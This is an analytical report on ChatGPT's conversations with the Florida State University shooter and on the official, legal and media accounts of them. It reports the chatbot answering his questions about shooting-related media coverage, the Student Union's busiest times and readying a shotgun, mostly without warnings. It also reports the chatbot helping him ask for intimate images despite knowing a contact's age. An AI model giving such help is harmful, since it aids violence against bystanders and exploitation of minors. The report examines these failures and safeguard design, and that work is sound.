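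WKMG quotes another message that Ikner may have sent the same morning. Upset about a failed attempt to date a girl, he asked what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and ChatGPT tried to console him. The station doesn't date the message but places it just before the question about FSU. He could also have sent it the night before, when he told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. None of the reports quotes ChatGPT's reply or says whether it included a crisis line.

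Ikner then asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" According to the Phoenix, ChatGPT began its answer two seconds later. The version of the answer in Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* says there would be a lockdown, condolences from the president, live news coverage, vigils, student protests and an argument over gun laws. It ends with an offer to explain how events would unfold in Florida, or how students and staff might feel.

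In the version Askins's lawyers quote, ChatGPT does not ask why he wanted to know and gives no warning. Their quotation is not quite complete, because it has an ellipsis just before the closing offer. But the Phoenix and WCTV do not report that ChatGPT challenged this question either.

WKMG writes that the question "appears to set off a plan" for the attack. The order of the messages cannot show whether the question prompted the plan or Ikner asked it because he had already decided to attack the campus. The published accounts do not specify when he took the guns from his parents' home. If he took them before that morning, he was probably already planning something when he asked.

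It is also unclear exactly when Ikner asked about the country's reaction. The Phoenix reports that he asked two hours before the shooting, which would be just before 10 a.m., but WKMG places the question before those about press coverage, which had begun by 9:27. The Phoenix probably rounded the figure, in which case Ikner asked at least two and a half hours before the first shot.

### Press coverage

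Ikner asked when the last school shooting had been. ChatGPT told him that one had happened two days earlier. He also asked why it had not been on television, according to WKMG, and ChatGPT suggested that it might have drawn little attention because nobody had died.

At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes for a shooting to get into the media. ChatGPT said there was no official threshold, then gave him a number and listed other circumstances that attract coverage. About a minute later he asked whether that number would be enough at FSU. ChatGPT replied that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage".

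Askins's lawyers quote both answers at length. ChatGPT gave no warning in either and did not ask Ikner why he wanted to know. In the second, it pointed to coverage of the 2014 shooting at FSU and invited him to ask more about how coverage differs between institutions.

A politics student could plausibly have asked the first question for an essay. The question about FSU is much harder to explain that way, because Ikner took a victim count from ChatGPT's answer and applied it to his own university. In the published extracts, ChatGPT was the first to connect deaths with media coverage, although it was answering his question about television.

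OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions" with information widely available from public sources, as Martin reported. This fairly describes the answer about the last school shooting, which anyone could have found in the news. It describes the answer about FSU less well, because ChatGPT predicted how reporters would cover a new shooting, while news archives would have shown only how they covered the one in 2014.

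### When the Student Union was busiest

ChatGPT answered with specific times and explained why students gather then. Neither the lawsuits nor the news reports mention ChatGPT asking why Ikner wanted to know. On an ordinary day there would have been little reason to ask, since students often want to avoid a queue.

WCTV noted that the attack took place within a period ChatGPT had named. Ikner may have used the answer to choose his time, and his long stay at the garage would make sense if he was waiting for a crowd. In May 2025, the grand jury concluded that the evidence suggested he "merely wanted to kill as many people as possible", according to FOX 35's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons*. Neither FOX 35 nor Caputo mentions ChatGPT in reporting that conclusion.

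But he kept getting in and out of his vehicle there and may have been hesitating. He was also an FSU student and probably knew roughly when its main student building filled up, so ChatGPT may only have confirmed this.

The sources disagree most about when he asked this question. WKMG puts it last, after the questions about guns, and WTXL says it came "before the chat went silent". WCTV puts it a few hours before the shooting. The Phoenix says his last question, at 11:54, was about the shotgun, and WCTV also reports a shotgun question three minutes before the shooting began.

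The shotgun question was almost certainly the last, because two newsrooms that have the transcripts connect it to a time, while WKMG and WTXL give no time for the question about the Union. The order in which WKMG and WTXL present the questions may still reflect something in the records. ChatGPT keeps conversations separate, so the question about the Union could have ended one conversation while Ikner asked about the shotgun in another. If so, ChatGPT may not have had access to all of that morning's questions when it answered the last one.

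### Courts and prisons

According to WCTV, Ikner asked what had happened to other mass shooters, whether most school shooters are convicted, and whether Florida has a maximum security prison. WKMG reports that he asked a similar question, whether all school shooters are held in maximum security prisons.

ChatGPT's answers appeared factual to WCTV's reporters. It told Ikner that Florida had "quite a few" maximum security prisons. Vandana Joshi's *Complaint* says that he also asked what would happen to the person responsible for a shooting at FSU, right after asking about the country's reaction. ChatGPT described the legal process, the likely sentence and the prospects in prison. The reports don't mention ChatGPT giving a warning or asking why he wanted to know.

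Despite his suicidal messages, Ikner seems to have at least considered that he might survive, since someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to ask about conviction and prison. He may have been weighing the punishment as a reason not to go ahead, or simply alternating between the ideas of dying and surviving. The published extracts do not include any reply from him to ChatGPT's answers.

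WCTV reports that Ikner asked about prisons and convictions a few hours before the shooting, and WKMG places its version of these questions after the ones about guns. He may have asked them at different times.

### Guns

The Phoenix newspaper reports that, within about two hours and "without questioning the context", ChatGPT explained how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun and described their safety mechanisms. WKMG calls ChatGPT's answers that day "detailed and technical".

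Ikner also asked about using a kind of ammunition in a gun not made for it. ChatGPT warned him that this would be dangerous, then wrote, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" This is the only reported time that day that ChatGPT asked about his purpose. The Phoenix does not report whether he answered.

The question was hardly a challenge, since ChatGPT went on to offer help choosing the right gun or ammunition, much as a gun shop assistant might. Joshi's lawyers say ChatGPT warned him that he could damage the weapon and injure the person firing it, but they do not report any mention of danger to other people.

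Her lawyers leave out ChatGPT's question. They say that ChatGPT discussed the idea further while "making no mention of what purpose" it would serve. Askins's lawyers omit the question too. The question does little to help OpenAI, but someone who read only the lawsuits would think that ChatGPT never asked what the ammunition was for.

The lawsuits may also be wrong about the handgun. Both say that ChatGPT identified it from a photograph, but the calibre each gives differs from that of the Glock that police found near Ikner and described in the statement of probable cause published by the City of Tallahassee. ChatGPT may have misidentified the gun, the lawyers may have misread the exchange, or Ikner may have uploaded a picture of another weapon. If ChatGPT misidentified the gun, some of its advice about it may have been wrong too.

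Ikner may have sent some of the gun questions from the garage. If the two-hour period the Phoenix reported ended with his last question at 11:54, he was on campus for about half of it. Both lawsuits allege that he used ChatGPT there, but the lawyers do not vouch for this, and nobody has published a message timed between 11:00 and 11:51. The full chat records should settle the question if they give a time for every message.

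At 11:54 he asked how to make the shotgun ready to fire. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions without asking why he needed to know, and offered to "tailor the answer" if he had a different model.

### Where was he at 11:54?

The two lawsuits disagree about where Ikner was when he asked ChatGPT about the shotgun. Joshi's lawyers say he had driven out of the garage and parked beside the Student Union. Askins's lawyers say he drove out of the garage "minutes after logging off", which would mean he asked while still in the garage.

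Both sets of lawyers say he left the garage at about 11:57. That is very hard to believe, because according to the grand jury he had already parked, tried the shotgun and fired the handgun by 11:57:24. The lawyers probably gave the time he reached the Union as the time he left the garage.

The timing in Joshi's version is also inconsistent. If Ikner left at 11:57 and asked his question after parking, he asked it after 11:57, but the Phoenix found it in the transcript at 11:54.

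The police time of 11:51 fits the other evidence much better. On that timeline, Ikner had left the garage about three minutes before he sent the message, and Askins's lawyers are wrong about where he was. He may have been on his way to the Union or already stopped there. According to Caputo, he parked at 11:57, which suggests that he was still on the way. But FOX 35 reports that he got out within the same minute and began shooting within seconds, so the jurors may have recorded when he got out rather than when he stopped.

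By the grand jury's timing, the last question came about two and a half to three and a half minutes before the first shot. The range is a minute wide because The Phoenix gives the time of the message without seconds. The police put the first shot slightly earlier, which would make the gap shorter. FOX 35's timeline begins at 11:57, but the station also says at one point that the shooting began at around 11:50, which, taken literally, would put the last question after the attack had started.

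### The gun that did not fire

The gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba with a handgun, and the evidence published so far indicates he used the same gun on everyone he wounded. ChatGPT's last answer was about the shotgun, which Joshi's and Askins's lawyers both say "failed to discharge".

Sources other than the lawsuits also indicate that the shotgun did not fire. Police wrote in the statement of probable cause that it "appeared to have a malfunction or was not loaded". They found spent handgun casings in and around the Union, but the only shotgun ammunition they list was unfired. Witnesses told investigators that the gun malfunctioned, according to FOX 35. Caputo describes the malfunction as the jurors' speculation, so the cause seems to have been unsettled when they indicted Ikner.

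No one has shown that the instructions in ChatGPT's last answer, at 11:54, helped to injure anybody. Askins's lawyers claim that without ChatGPT's assistance Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack. The last answer is poor support for that claim, although news reports have featured it prominently because it came so close to the first shot.

Nobody has said publicly whether the answer was correct or whether Ikner followed it. The grand jury concluded that the shotgun's failure slowed the attack, WLRN (2025) reported, so ChatGPT may have accidentally prevented some deaths if its answer was wrong. If the answer was right, Ikner may have made a mistake or had a faulty gun, and only luck kept the answer from doing harm.

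The answer may still have given Ikner the confidence to get out of the vehicle, though the transcript could hardly prove this. It also bears on one of the seven counts of attempted murder, because pointing the shotgun is the only thing the police statement says Ikner did to J.W.

The earlier answers about the handgun could have mattered more, because that gun worked. It is unclear how much he needed them. He had taken part in the sheriff's training programmes, but the published accounts do not say whether anyone had taught him to shoot. His basic questions that morning suggest he was unsure how to use either weapon, or at least wanted to check.

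## How did Florida officials describe the chats, and do the records bear them out?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in April 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most people. The published transcripts support only part of this. ChatGPT explained how two guns worked, answered a question about ammunition and told him when the Student Union was busiest, but no newsroom has published an exchange in which it chose a gun or a place for him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only given facts that anyone could find. That description is closer to the transcripts but also not entirely accurate.

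### What Uthmeier said in April

Uthmeier's first statement, a video of 9 April, was vague. According to WLRN, he said his office had learned that ChatGPT "may have likely been used to assist the murderer", but he gave no example of a message. He called Ikner a murderer although no jury had tried him.

By 21 April Uthmeier's prosecutors had done an initial review of the chats, and at a news conference in Tampa he was much more specific. The fullest quotations are in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026). Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on his choice of gun, on "which ammo went with which gun" and on whether a gun would work at short range. He said it had also advised Ikner on what time of day he could "interact with more people" and where on campus to find them. According to NPR, Uthmeier also said that "we cannot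 have AI bots that are advising people on how to kill others".

Uthmeier's best-known remark exists in two versions. At the news conference, he said his prosecutors had told him that if a person had been at the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". He immediately conceded that ChatGPT "is not a person", but said he still had a duty to investigate, according to Jacksonville Today's *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (2026). That day's press release from the Florida Attorney General's Office leaves out the concession and presents the remark as Uthmeier's own opinion: "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

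The release also contains no messages from Ikner or ChatGPT, and it omits the claims about guns, ammunition, time and place. Someone who read only the release would learn that prosecutors had read the chats, but not what they had found.

Whether a person would have faced charges depends on what that person knew, and Uthmeier assumes in his comparison that one person heard everything. A shop assistant who explained a shotgun, or a student who said when the Union was full, would have had no reason to suspect anything, but someone who had also heard Ikner ask that morning about a shooting at FSU would have had a strong reason.

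State Attorney Jack Campbell, whose office was prosecuting Ikner and had released the records, would confirm to WPTV only that "certainly there is evidence concerning ChatGPT". Uthmeier, who described the messages to the public, was not prosecuting the case. He was also running for a full term that November, which gave him a reason to use strong language, though that doesn't make his claims false.

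### The state's civil complaint

Uthmeier's office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Only about seven paragraphs of the 83-page *Complaint* are about the shooting, although the Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* reported that the suit "grew in part out of" it. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reported that in September the office asked the judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures.

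Although prosecutors in Uthmeier's office had read the chats, the state's lawyers took every quotation from the lawsuit that Vandana Joshi, Tiru Chabba's widow, had filed in May, and they cite her suit in the footnotes. They allege everything except OpenAI's public statements only "upon information and belief", without vouching for it. They may have wanted to keep the evidence in the criminal investigation separate from the civil case.

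The state's account does not independently confirm Joshi's. Her lawyers quoted Uthmeier's remark about murder charges in their *Complaint*, and three weeks later his office quoted their lawsuit in its own lawsuit.

The state's lawyers also made some mistakes. They write that ChatGPT explained the handgun to Ikner "minutes before" the attack. According to the Florida Phoenix's report in Orlando Weekly, his question at 11:54 was about the shotgun, which did not fire. He had asked about the handgun sometime in the previous two hours or so, and the lawyers probably merged the two answers. The mistake matters because it connects ChatGPT's last answer to the gun that killed Robert Morales and Chabba.

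They also write that Ikner asked how many people "he'd need to kill to become notorious". In the transcripts, he asked how many victims it usually takes for a shooting to get into the media, and did not mention himself or fame.

The state's lawyers make another mistake, probably taken from Joshi's lawyers, when they say Ikner asked about a shooting at FSU after he had asked about ammunition and the Union. WKMG, working from the transcripts, puts the FSU question before both. The mistake makes the state's case against OpenAI look weaker than it is, because ChatGPT answered the practical questions after Ikner had raised the subject of a shooting on his own campus.

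Florida officials also make a strange choice of quotation to show that ChatGPT told Ikner when the Union was busy. The attack took place around midday on a Thursday, but they quote a sentence about evenings on a different day. Joshi's lawyers had quoted the part of the answer that covers the time of the attack.

### Did ChatGPT advise him on which gun to use?

Ikner asked how a shotgun and a handgun worked, and ChatGPT gave him factual answers. He never asked which gun to use in the published messages. The reports include no stated purpose for his questions.

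The lawsuits give another reason to doubt Uthmeier's claim. Joshi's lawyers allege that Ikner uploaded photographs of guns "he had obtained" from his stepmother and that ChatGPT identified them. Madison Askins's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons he had uploaded. If so, he had the guns, or at least had access to them, before he asked ChatGPT about them. According to the grand jury, both guns came from his parents' home, so he seems to have used what was in the house. Even the state's lawyers write that he wanted to know how "his Glock" worked.

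ChatGPT could still have helped him choose between the two. Joshi's lawyers accuse it of giving him information he used to plan "what weapons to use", but they quote no exchange in which it did so. They also mention conversations about obtaining suppressors, without saying what he asked or what ChatGPT answered.

At least five newsrooms had the transcripts, and a reply in which ChatGPT recommended a gun would have been the most newsworthy line in them. Uthmeier's prosecutors may still have found such a reply among the 13,000 messages if reporters missed it or decided not to print it. Some newsrooms may have held back details about weapons for safety reasons.

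The state's lawyers quote an answer in which ChatGPT recommended a particular rifle to Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist, when he simulated planning a mass shooting. The lawyers put it in the same sentence as Ikner's question about the handgun, so a hurried reader could easily think Ikner had received it.

### Ammunition and short range

The chats better support Uthmeier's statement about "which ammo went with which gun". Ikner asked whether he could use one kind of ammunition in a gun not made for it, and ChatGPT told him this would be dangerous. Taken alone, that answer is a safety warning.

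Joshi's lawyers allege, and the state's lawyers repeat, that ChatGPT then mentioned a product that might get round the problem. If they are right, ChatGPT warned Ikner about the problem and then helped him with it, which would put the exchange somewhere between a factual answer and advice. It would still not be advice sought for an attack, since Ikner had not said what he wanted the ammunition for, and there is no sign in the published police evidence that he tried the product.

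The most serious allegations about guns appear only in the lawsuits. Joshi's lawyers say that Ikner and ChatGPT discussed which ammunition does the most harm to a person, how deadly a shotgun is at close range, and how likely gunshot wounds are to kill. Newsrooms that had the transcripts have not reported these conversations.

Mazzei reports that Uthmeier pointed to exchanges in which Ikner asked about a gun's power at short range, which gives some support to one of the conversations that Joshi's lawyers describe. Uthmeier said this nearly three weeks before Joshi sued, so he cannot have taken it from her lawyers. They could have taken it from him, but they describe the conversation in more detail than he did. It therefore probably took place, though nobody has published Ikner's question, ChatGPT's answer or the date.

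A hunter or a nervous householder might ask about short range. They would have less obvious reason to ask how often wounds are fatal, but a man thinking about killing himself might, and Ikner often told ChatGPT that he was suicidal. Without the messages, it's impossible to tell whether the questions were signs of danger to himself or to others. The state's lawyers do not repeat these allegations in their account of the FSU shooting, although they copied much milder ones from the same lawsuit.

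### When and where people gather

Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on both time and place. The transcripts seem to contain only one exchange that covers both. In WKMG's version, Ikner asked, "What time is it busiest in the FSU student union?" ChatGPT told him the busiest hours, but Ikner had chosen the building himself in his question.

No published message shows Ikner asking where people gather on campus or ChatGPT suggesting a place to attack, so the published evidence does not support Uthmeier's claim about the place. He may have been loosely describing ChatGPT's answer about the Union, in which it confirmed that the building gets crowded.

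He said ChatGPT had advised Ikner on a time that would be "appropriate for the shooting". It did give a time, but Ikner's question did not mention a shooting. In the answer Joshi's lawyers quote, ChatGPT writes about meals, socialising and events. This was a factual answer to something any student might ask. It would look worse if Ikner had asked about a shooting earlier in the same conversation, but the published extracts do not show whether he did.

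Uthmeier had stronger evidence available. Ikner asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and whether a particular number of victims there would bring media coverage. He did not say he was planning an attack, but of his published questions, these come closest to seeking advice for one.

Yet none of the reports from Tampa say that Uthmeier mentioned either question. He spoke about a weapon, a time and a place, which sound like the help an accomplice gives. But Ikner's purpose was hardest to see in the messages about those things.

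### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters responded on 21 April that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime". She said it had given "factual responses to questions" using information widely available online, and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. Martin reported that a second spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, repeated those claims word for word when Joshi sued in May. Waters also told NPR that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day for legitimate purposes and that OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards to "detect harmful intent".

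Two weeks earlier, the company had put it differently, saying in a statement that WBBJ published, "We build ChatGPT to understand people's intent." By that standard, an accurate answer can still be a bad one, because the same fact can be harmless to give one user and dangerous to give another. In September, OpenAI's lawyers told a federal court that the company could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These positions are compatible, because software built to understand intent can still fail to do so. But the statement about intent makes it harder to defend the answers just by saying that they were factual.

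Most of the answers were, as WCTV's reporters also found. The clearest exception from that morning is ChatGPT's prediction of how the media would cover a shooting at FSU.

Waters was probably right that most of the information was public. Gun makers publish manuals, and regular visitors to the Union know when the queues are long. But ChatGPT saved Ikner the work of finding and adapting the information, and Waters did not address this in her statement. For example, ChatGPT offered to adjust its last answer if he had a different model of shotgun.

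One line in the transcripts does not fit her description, because it was neither a fact nor a response to Ikner's question. After the warning about ammunition, ChatGPT asked him what he was planning to use it for and wrote, "I can help recommend the right kind of firearm or ammo." The Phoenix does not report that he had asked for a recommendation.

The offer did not encourage a crime, because people buy guns and ammunition legally for many purposes and ChatGPT had just asked Ikner about his. Of the published messages, this one comes closest to Uthmeier's claim that ChatGPT advised Ikner on what gun to use. But ChatGPT only offered advice, and there is no report that he accepted. If he had answered its question truthfully, ChatGPT might have refused to continue.

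The published record supports OpenAI on whether ChatGPT encouraged Ikner to carry out the shooting. Joshi's lawyers allege that ChatGPT "helped convince him that violent acts can be required to bring about change", but they quote no message in which it did. None of the extracts published by newsrooms shows it urging him to hurt anyone.

The statement would be wrong if it covered the whole year of messages. In March 2025, ChatGPT helped Ikner ask a girl for intimate pictures, months after he had told it about a 15-year-old he was talking to online. The Phoenix suggested that ChatGPT had either forgotten her age or taken her for someone else. Waters and Pusateri were answering questions about the shooting and probably did not have this exchange in mind.

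### How the claims changed in retelling

Uthmeier's claims became stronger as the Associated Press repeated them. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026), the agency's first report from Tampa, did not mention guns, times or places. The fuller version that Jacksonville Today ran the next day said that "prosecutors believe" ChatGPT gave the advice, and it named Uthmeier as the source. But it changed his phrase about interacting with more people to "the most potential victims". It also changed "which ammo went with which gun", a question of what fits, to what type of ammunition to use, which suggests that ChatGPT picked ammunition for the attack.

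On the morning of 11 May, the agency wrote that "prosecutors say" ChatGPT had advised Ikner on these things (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). The sentence no longer named Uthmeier, so readers could reasonably think the claim came from the prosecutors in the murder case. Campbell, who leads those prosecutors, had refused to discuss the messages.

Less than four hours later, PBS carried an updated version in which "state authorities disclosed" that ChatGPT had given Ikner information to "maximize victims". The word "disclosed" presents Uthmeier's claim as an established fact. The update was more accurate in one respect, because it replaced "advised" with "gave information" when describing what ChatGPT did.

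A remark about press coverage changed the most when others described it. When Ikner asked how many victims it takes to get into the media, ChatGPT listed circumstances in which a smaller number is enough, including the involvement of children. He had not asked about children, and ChatGPT did not suggest attacking any. Joshi's lawyers quoted the answer in full but called it "advice" and "recommendations".

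The updated Associated Press report then attributed the remark to "authorities", although it appears in Joshi's lawsuit and in none of Uthmeier's published statements from April. *ChatGPT told FSU shooter to target children to 'draw more attention'* (2026), published by the conservative news site The Post Millennial, went further by presenting the remark as an instruction. Its headline credits the claim to the lawsuit, but Joshi's lawyers do not allege that ChatGPT told Ikner to target children. The article quotes ChatGPT's words further down, and they show that the headline is wrong.

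The exaggeration may help OpenAI, because the company can truthfully deny that ChatGPT told anyone to target children. OpenAI would find it harder to explain why ChatGPT, just after a user asked about a shooting at his own university, told him what gets such attacks into the news.

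## Did ChatGPT or OpenAI notice any danger?

ChatGPT responded to some individual warning signs in Ikner's messages. It mentioned a suicide hotline, suggested therapy and told him that something he described was illegal. In the published extracts, it never connects his suicidal messages with his questions about guns and about a shooting at FSU. No public source shows whether OpenAI's automated systems or staff flagged his account before the attack.

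### ChatGPT's reactions over the year

WCTV's reporters found that ChatGPT told Ikner about 988, the American suicide and crisis line, at least once. Madison Askins's lawyers allege in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that it gave him a hotline twice. Both counts may be right, and either is low given that Ikner had been writing about suicide since March 2024.

OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to talk of self-harm with sympathy and steer people towards help. ChatGPT is also supposed to refer Americans who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line. Some of Ikner's messages may not have counted as expressing intent, since he also asked factual questions, such as whether a suicide would make the local news. Askins's lawyers say ChatGPT answered questions about suicide with statistics and a discussion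 of the effects on other people.

Her lawyers also say that ChatGPT confirmed some of his symptoms and advised him to seek therapy. The chats probably included this advice, since mentioning it slightly helps the company they are suing.

ChatGPT sometimes refused or objected. The Florida Phoenix reported in Orlando Weekly that ChatGPT broke off a sexual role-play a few days before the shooting when Ikner's requests became more extreme. It also told him that his online contact with a 15-year-old girl was illegal. Later, it seems to have lost that context and helped him ask an online girlfriend, possibly the same girl, for intimate pictures. To object to that request, ChatGPT needed a fact that Ikner had mentioned months before.

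WCTV's reporters saw no sign that ChatGPT confronted Ikner about his suicidal thoughts, the campus or the guns. The closest it came was asking what he planned to use some ammunition for. The reporters may have missed a warning somewhere in the 13,000 messages, but OpenAI would have good reason to point one out and has mentioned none in its published statements.

### Judging one message

Most of Ikner's questions on 17 April would look harmless alone but dangerous in sequence. How much of a sequence a safeguard covers depends on whether it checks the latest message, the whole conversation, or everything an account has sent over months.

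A system that checked each message separately could have caught Ikner's suicidal statements, and perhaps his question about whether a particular number of victims at FSU would bring media coverage. It would probably have missed his questions about the Student Union and the shotgun. To avoid answering those, ChatGPT would have to refuse the same information to ordinary students and new gun owners.

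Even a filter for explicit messages would raise a very large number of alarms. OpenAI's estimate of explicit suicidal conversations implies about 1.35 million people a week. ChatGPT can easily show them all a hotline number, but reporting them all to the police wouldn't help prevent shootings and might stop people from asking for help.

### Judging one conversation

A system analysing all of Ikner's questions from 17 April together would have needed to detect the shift from school shootings in the news to his own university and the means of attacking it.

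Many people would innocently ask some of those questions, though few would ask all of them in one morning. ChatGPT told Ikner that a school shooting had happened two days earlier, so students, parents and reporters were probably asking similar things that week. Someone frightened by the news might also ask how to use a gun for protection.

Ikner may have started a new conversation to ask about the guns. If he did, a safeguard that checked only that conversation would have had only a few questions about guns to assess.

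OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards. This could explain why Ikner saw the hotline number so rarely. It explains the answers about FSU less well, because reports mention no warning even when he first asked about a shooting there, and none says that the conversation was already long.

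### Judging an account over months

Ikner's full ChatGPT history contained the most evidence of danger, from his messages about suicide and Timothy McVeigh in 2024 to his despair on the night before the attack. Askins's lawyers cite much of this history when they allege that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots".

ChatGPT had no known system at the time for noticing danger across separate conversations, since its memory function was meant for personalising replies. Four months after the shooting, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond safely when someone mentions suicide in one conversation and then starts another.

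A longer history also gives a system more chances to be wrong. Over a year, many heavy users will have been unhappy, read about a terrorist and asked something about guns. If a system wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of 900 million users, it would flag 9,000 innocent people. If it also found ten real attackers, about 99.9% of its flags would be false. OpenAI's staff could read 9,000 accounts, but the police could not sensibly treat them all as suspects. The system would also have to keep records of people's worst moments, which many users would resent.

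Even an accurate system would have had only about two and a half hours to act on 17 April after Ikner asked about media coverage, and less after he asked about guns. ChatGPT could have refused to answer within seconds. For a police referral to work, OpenAI's staff would have had to read the messages, judge the threat and contact the police, who would then have had to find him before 11:57. An alarm days or weeks earlier would have allowed more time, but it would have been based on messages in which, as far as published records show, he made no threat and described no plan.

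Recognising danger also does not help if the chatbot answers anyway. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested several companies' chatbots and found that most gave guidance on weapons, tactics and targets. In one exchange described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles.

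### What rules applied in April 2025?

OpenAI said in the August 2025 post that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

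Under that policy, Ikner's most explicit warnings would not have gone to the police, because they concerned his own death. His questions about FSU could have qualified for referral, but in the messages published so far he never wrote that he intended to hurt anyone, so reviewers would have had to infer that intent.

OpenAI described its review team in the present tense without saying when the arrangement began, so the post does not establish which rules applied at the time of the shooting four months earlier. Florida's attorney general has subpoenaed policies that may eventually show prosecutors what reviewers were supposed to do on 17 April.

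More is publicly known about how OpenAI wanted the chatbot itself to behave. In May 2024 it published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should respond to users. Askins's lawyers allege that this document began to soften earlier refusals and that later versions narrowed the list of forbidden subjects. They refer only to "certain dangerous content", so it is unclear whether an earlier ChatGPT would have refused any of Ikner's questions. Their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively depends partly on these changes.

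### Did OpenAI flag the account?

The chat records cannot show whether ChatGPT or OpenAI noticed any danger, because they contain only the messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. Any record of a flag inside OpenAI would be in the company's own files. Askins's lawyers say that ChatGPT "failed to escalate the situation for human review", but they do not explain how they know.

Ikner was still getting answers at 11:54, so OpenAI had not blocked his account by then. The company says it identified his account and told law enforcement about it after learning of the shooting, which suggests that its staff were not already investigating him. But an automated system could have flagged one of his conversations, and a reviewer could have dismissed it or nobody could have read it.

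If the software never flagged Ikner, OpenAI needed better detection, but if a reviewer saw his messages and let them pass, better detection alone would not have helped.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In a Canadian case, OpenAI's automated system did flag a user's conversations about weapons in June 2025, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. OpenAI employees debated whether to alert Canadian police and decided against it. In February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people, five of them schoolchildren, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

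OpenAI banned the account instead of contacting the police. The company said its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the standard for contacting the police, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press report. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account. Mother Jones reports that the company later confirmed the ban, and that victims and their families sued in April 2026, claiming OpenAI had known about the planned attack.

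The Canadian case is the best available clue to OpenAI's procedures in April 2025. By June, two months before it published its policy, the company had automated flags and staff who could consider a police referral. It probably had a similar system when Ikner was writing, though its threshold may have been different.

The two cases also differ in how much time OpenAI had. Eight months passed between the Canadian ban and the shooting there, so a referral would have given police months to investigate. Ikner asked his most specific questions on the morning of the attack. A ban would not have taken away the guns in either case, and the second Canadian account shows how easily someone can get around a ban.

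### What OpenAI changed in 2026

After the Canadian shooting, OpenAI told lawmakers there that under its new protocols it would have referred the banned account to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 21 April that the company was still working on policies for warning law enforcement about high-risk conversations.

A week later, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems look for signs of violence, and trained staff then read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". The most serious cases are investigated further. OpenAI now says it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others, whereas in 2025 it said only that it "may" do so.

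OpenAI also says reviewers can refer a case even if the user does not state the target, means and timing of an attack. This could matter in a case like Ikner's, because he named a place and asked about guns but, as far as is known, never announced a plan. A reviewer who read everything he wrote that morning might well have thought the risk was credible.

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes a higher threshold for referrals. Companies would refer threats to the authorities if human reviewers found them credible, specific and imminent, and would decide for themselves what to do about messages that are worrying but not clearly illegal. Ikner's questions would probably have fallen into the second category, because he asked about a shooting without threatening one.

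The change most relevant to Ikner's long record came in May. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations to withhold details or calm the user. A note about Ikner's despair on the night of 16 April could have led ChatGPT to treat his gun questions the next morning differently. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, so any notes about his 2024 messages might have expired by then.

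In OpenAI's tests with dangerous requests spread across several conversations, the summaries increased the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. Within a single long conversation, the company's updates increased it by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the 52% increase could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to about 30% of the total, or from 60% to about 91%.

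OpenAI also tested ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do not make ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people. But the test is a poor measure of how often the system wrongly treats someone as dangerous, because such people would be a tiny share of any ordinary sample.

Some of OpenAI's other changes would have done little in Ikner's case. The parental controls it introduced in autumn 2025 are for teenagers, and Ikner was 20. In April 2026, OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if they needed support, but Ikner would have had to choose one himself.

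### The Everytown study

Everytown for Gun Safety, an American gun-control group, published *Artificially Assisted Gun Violence* on 26 September 2026. The report examines real cases in which chatbots assisted gun violence and compares AI companies' policies on guns and suicide. According to the summary quoted in Knighton's *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots* (2026), it concludes that companies could save lives with "minor adjustments" to their products and rules.

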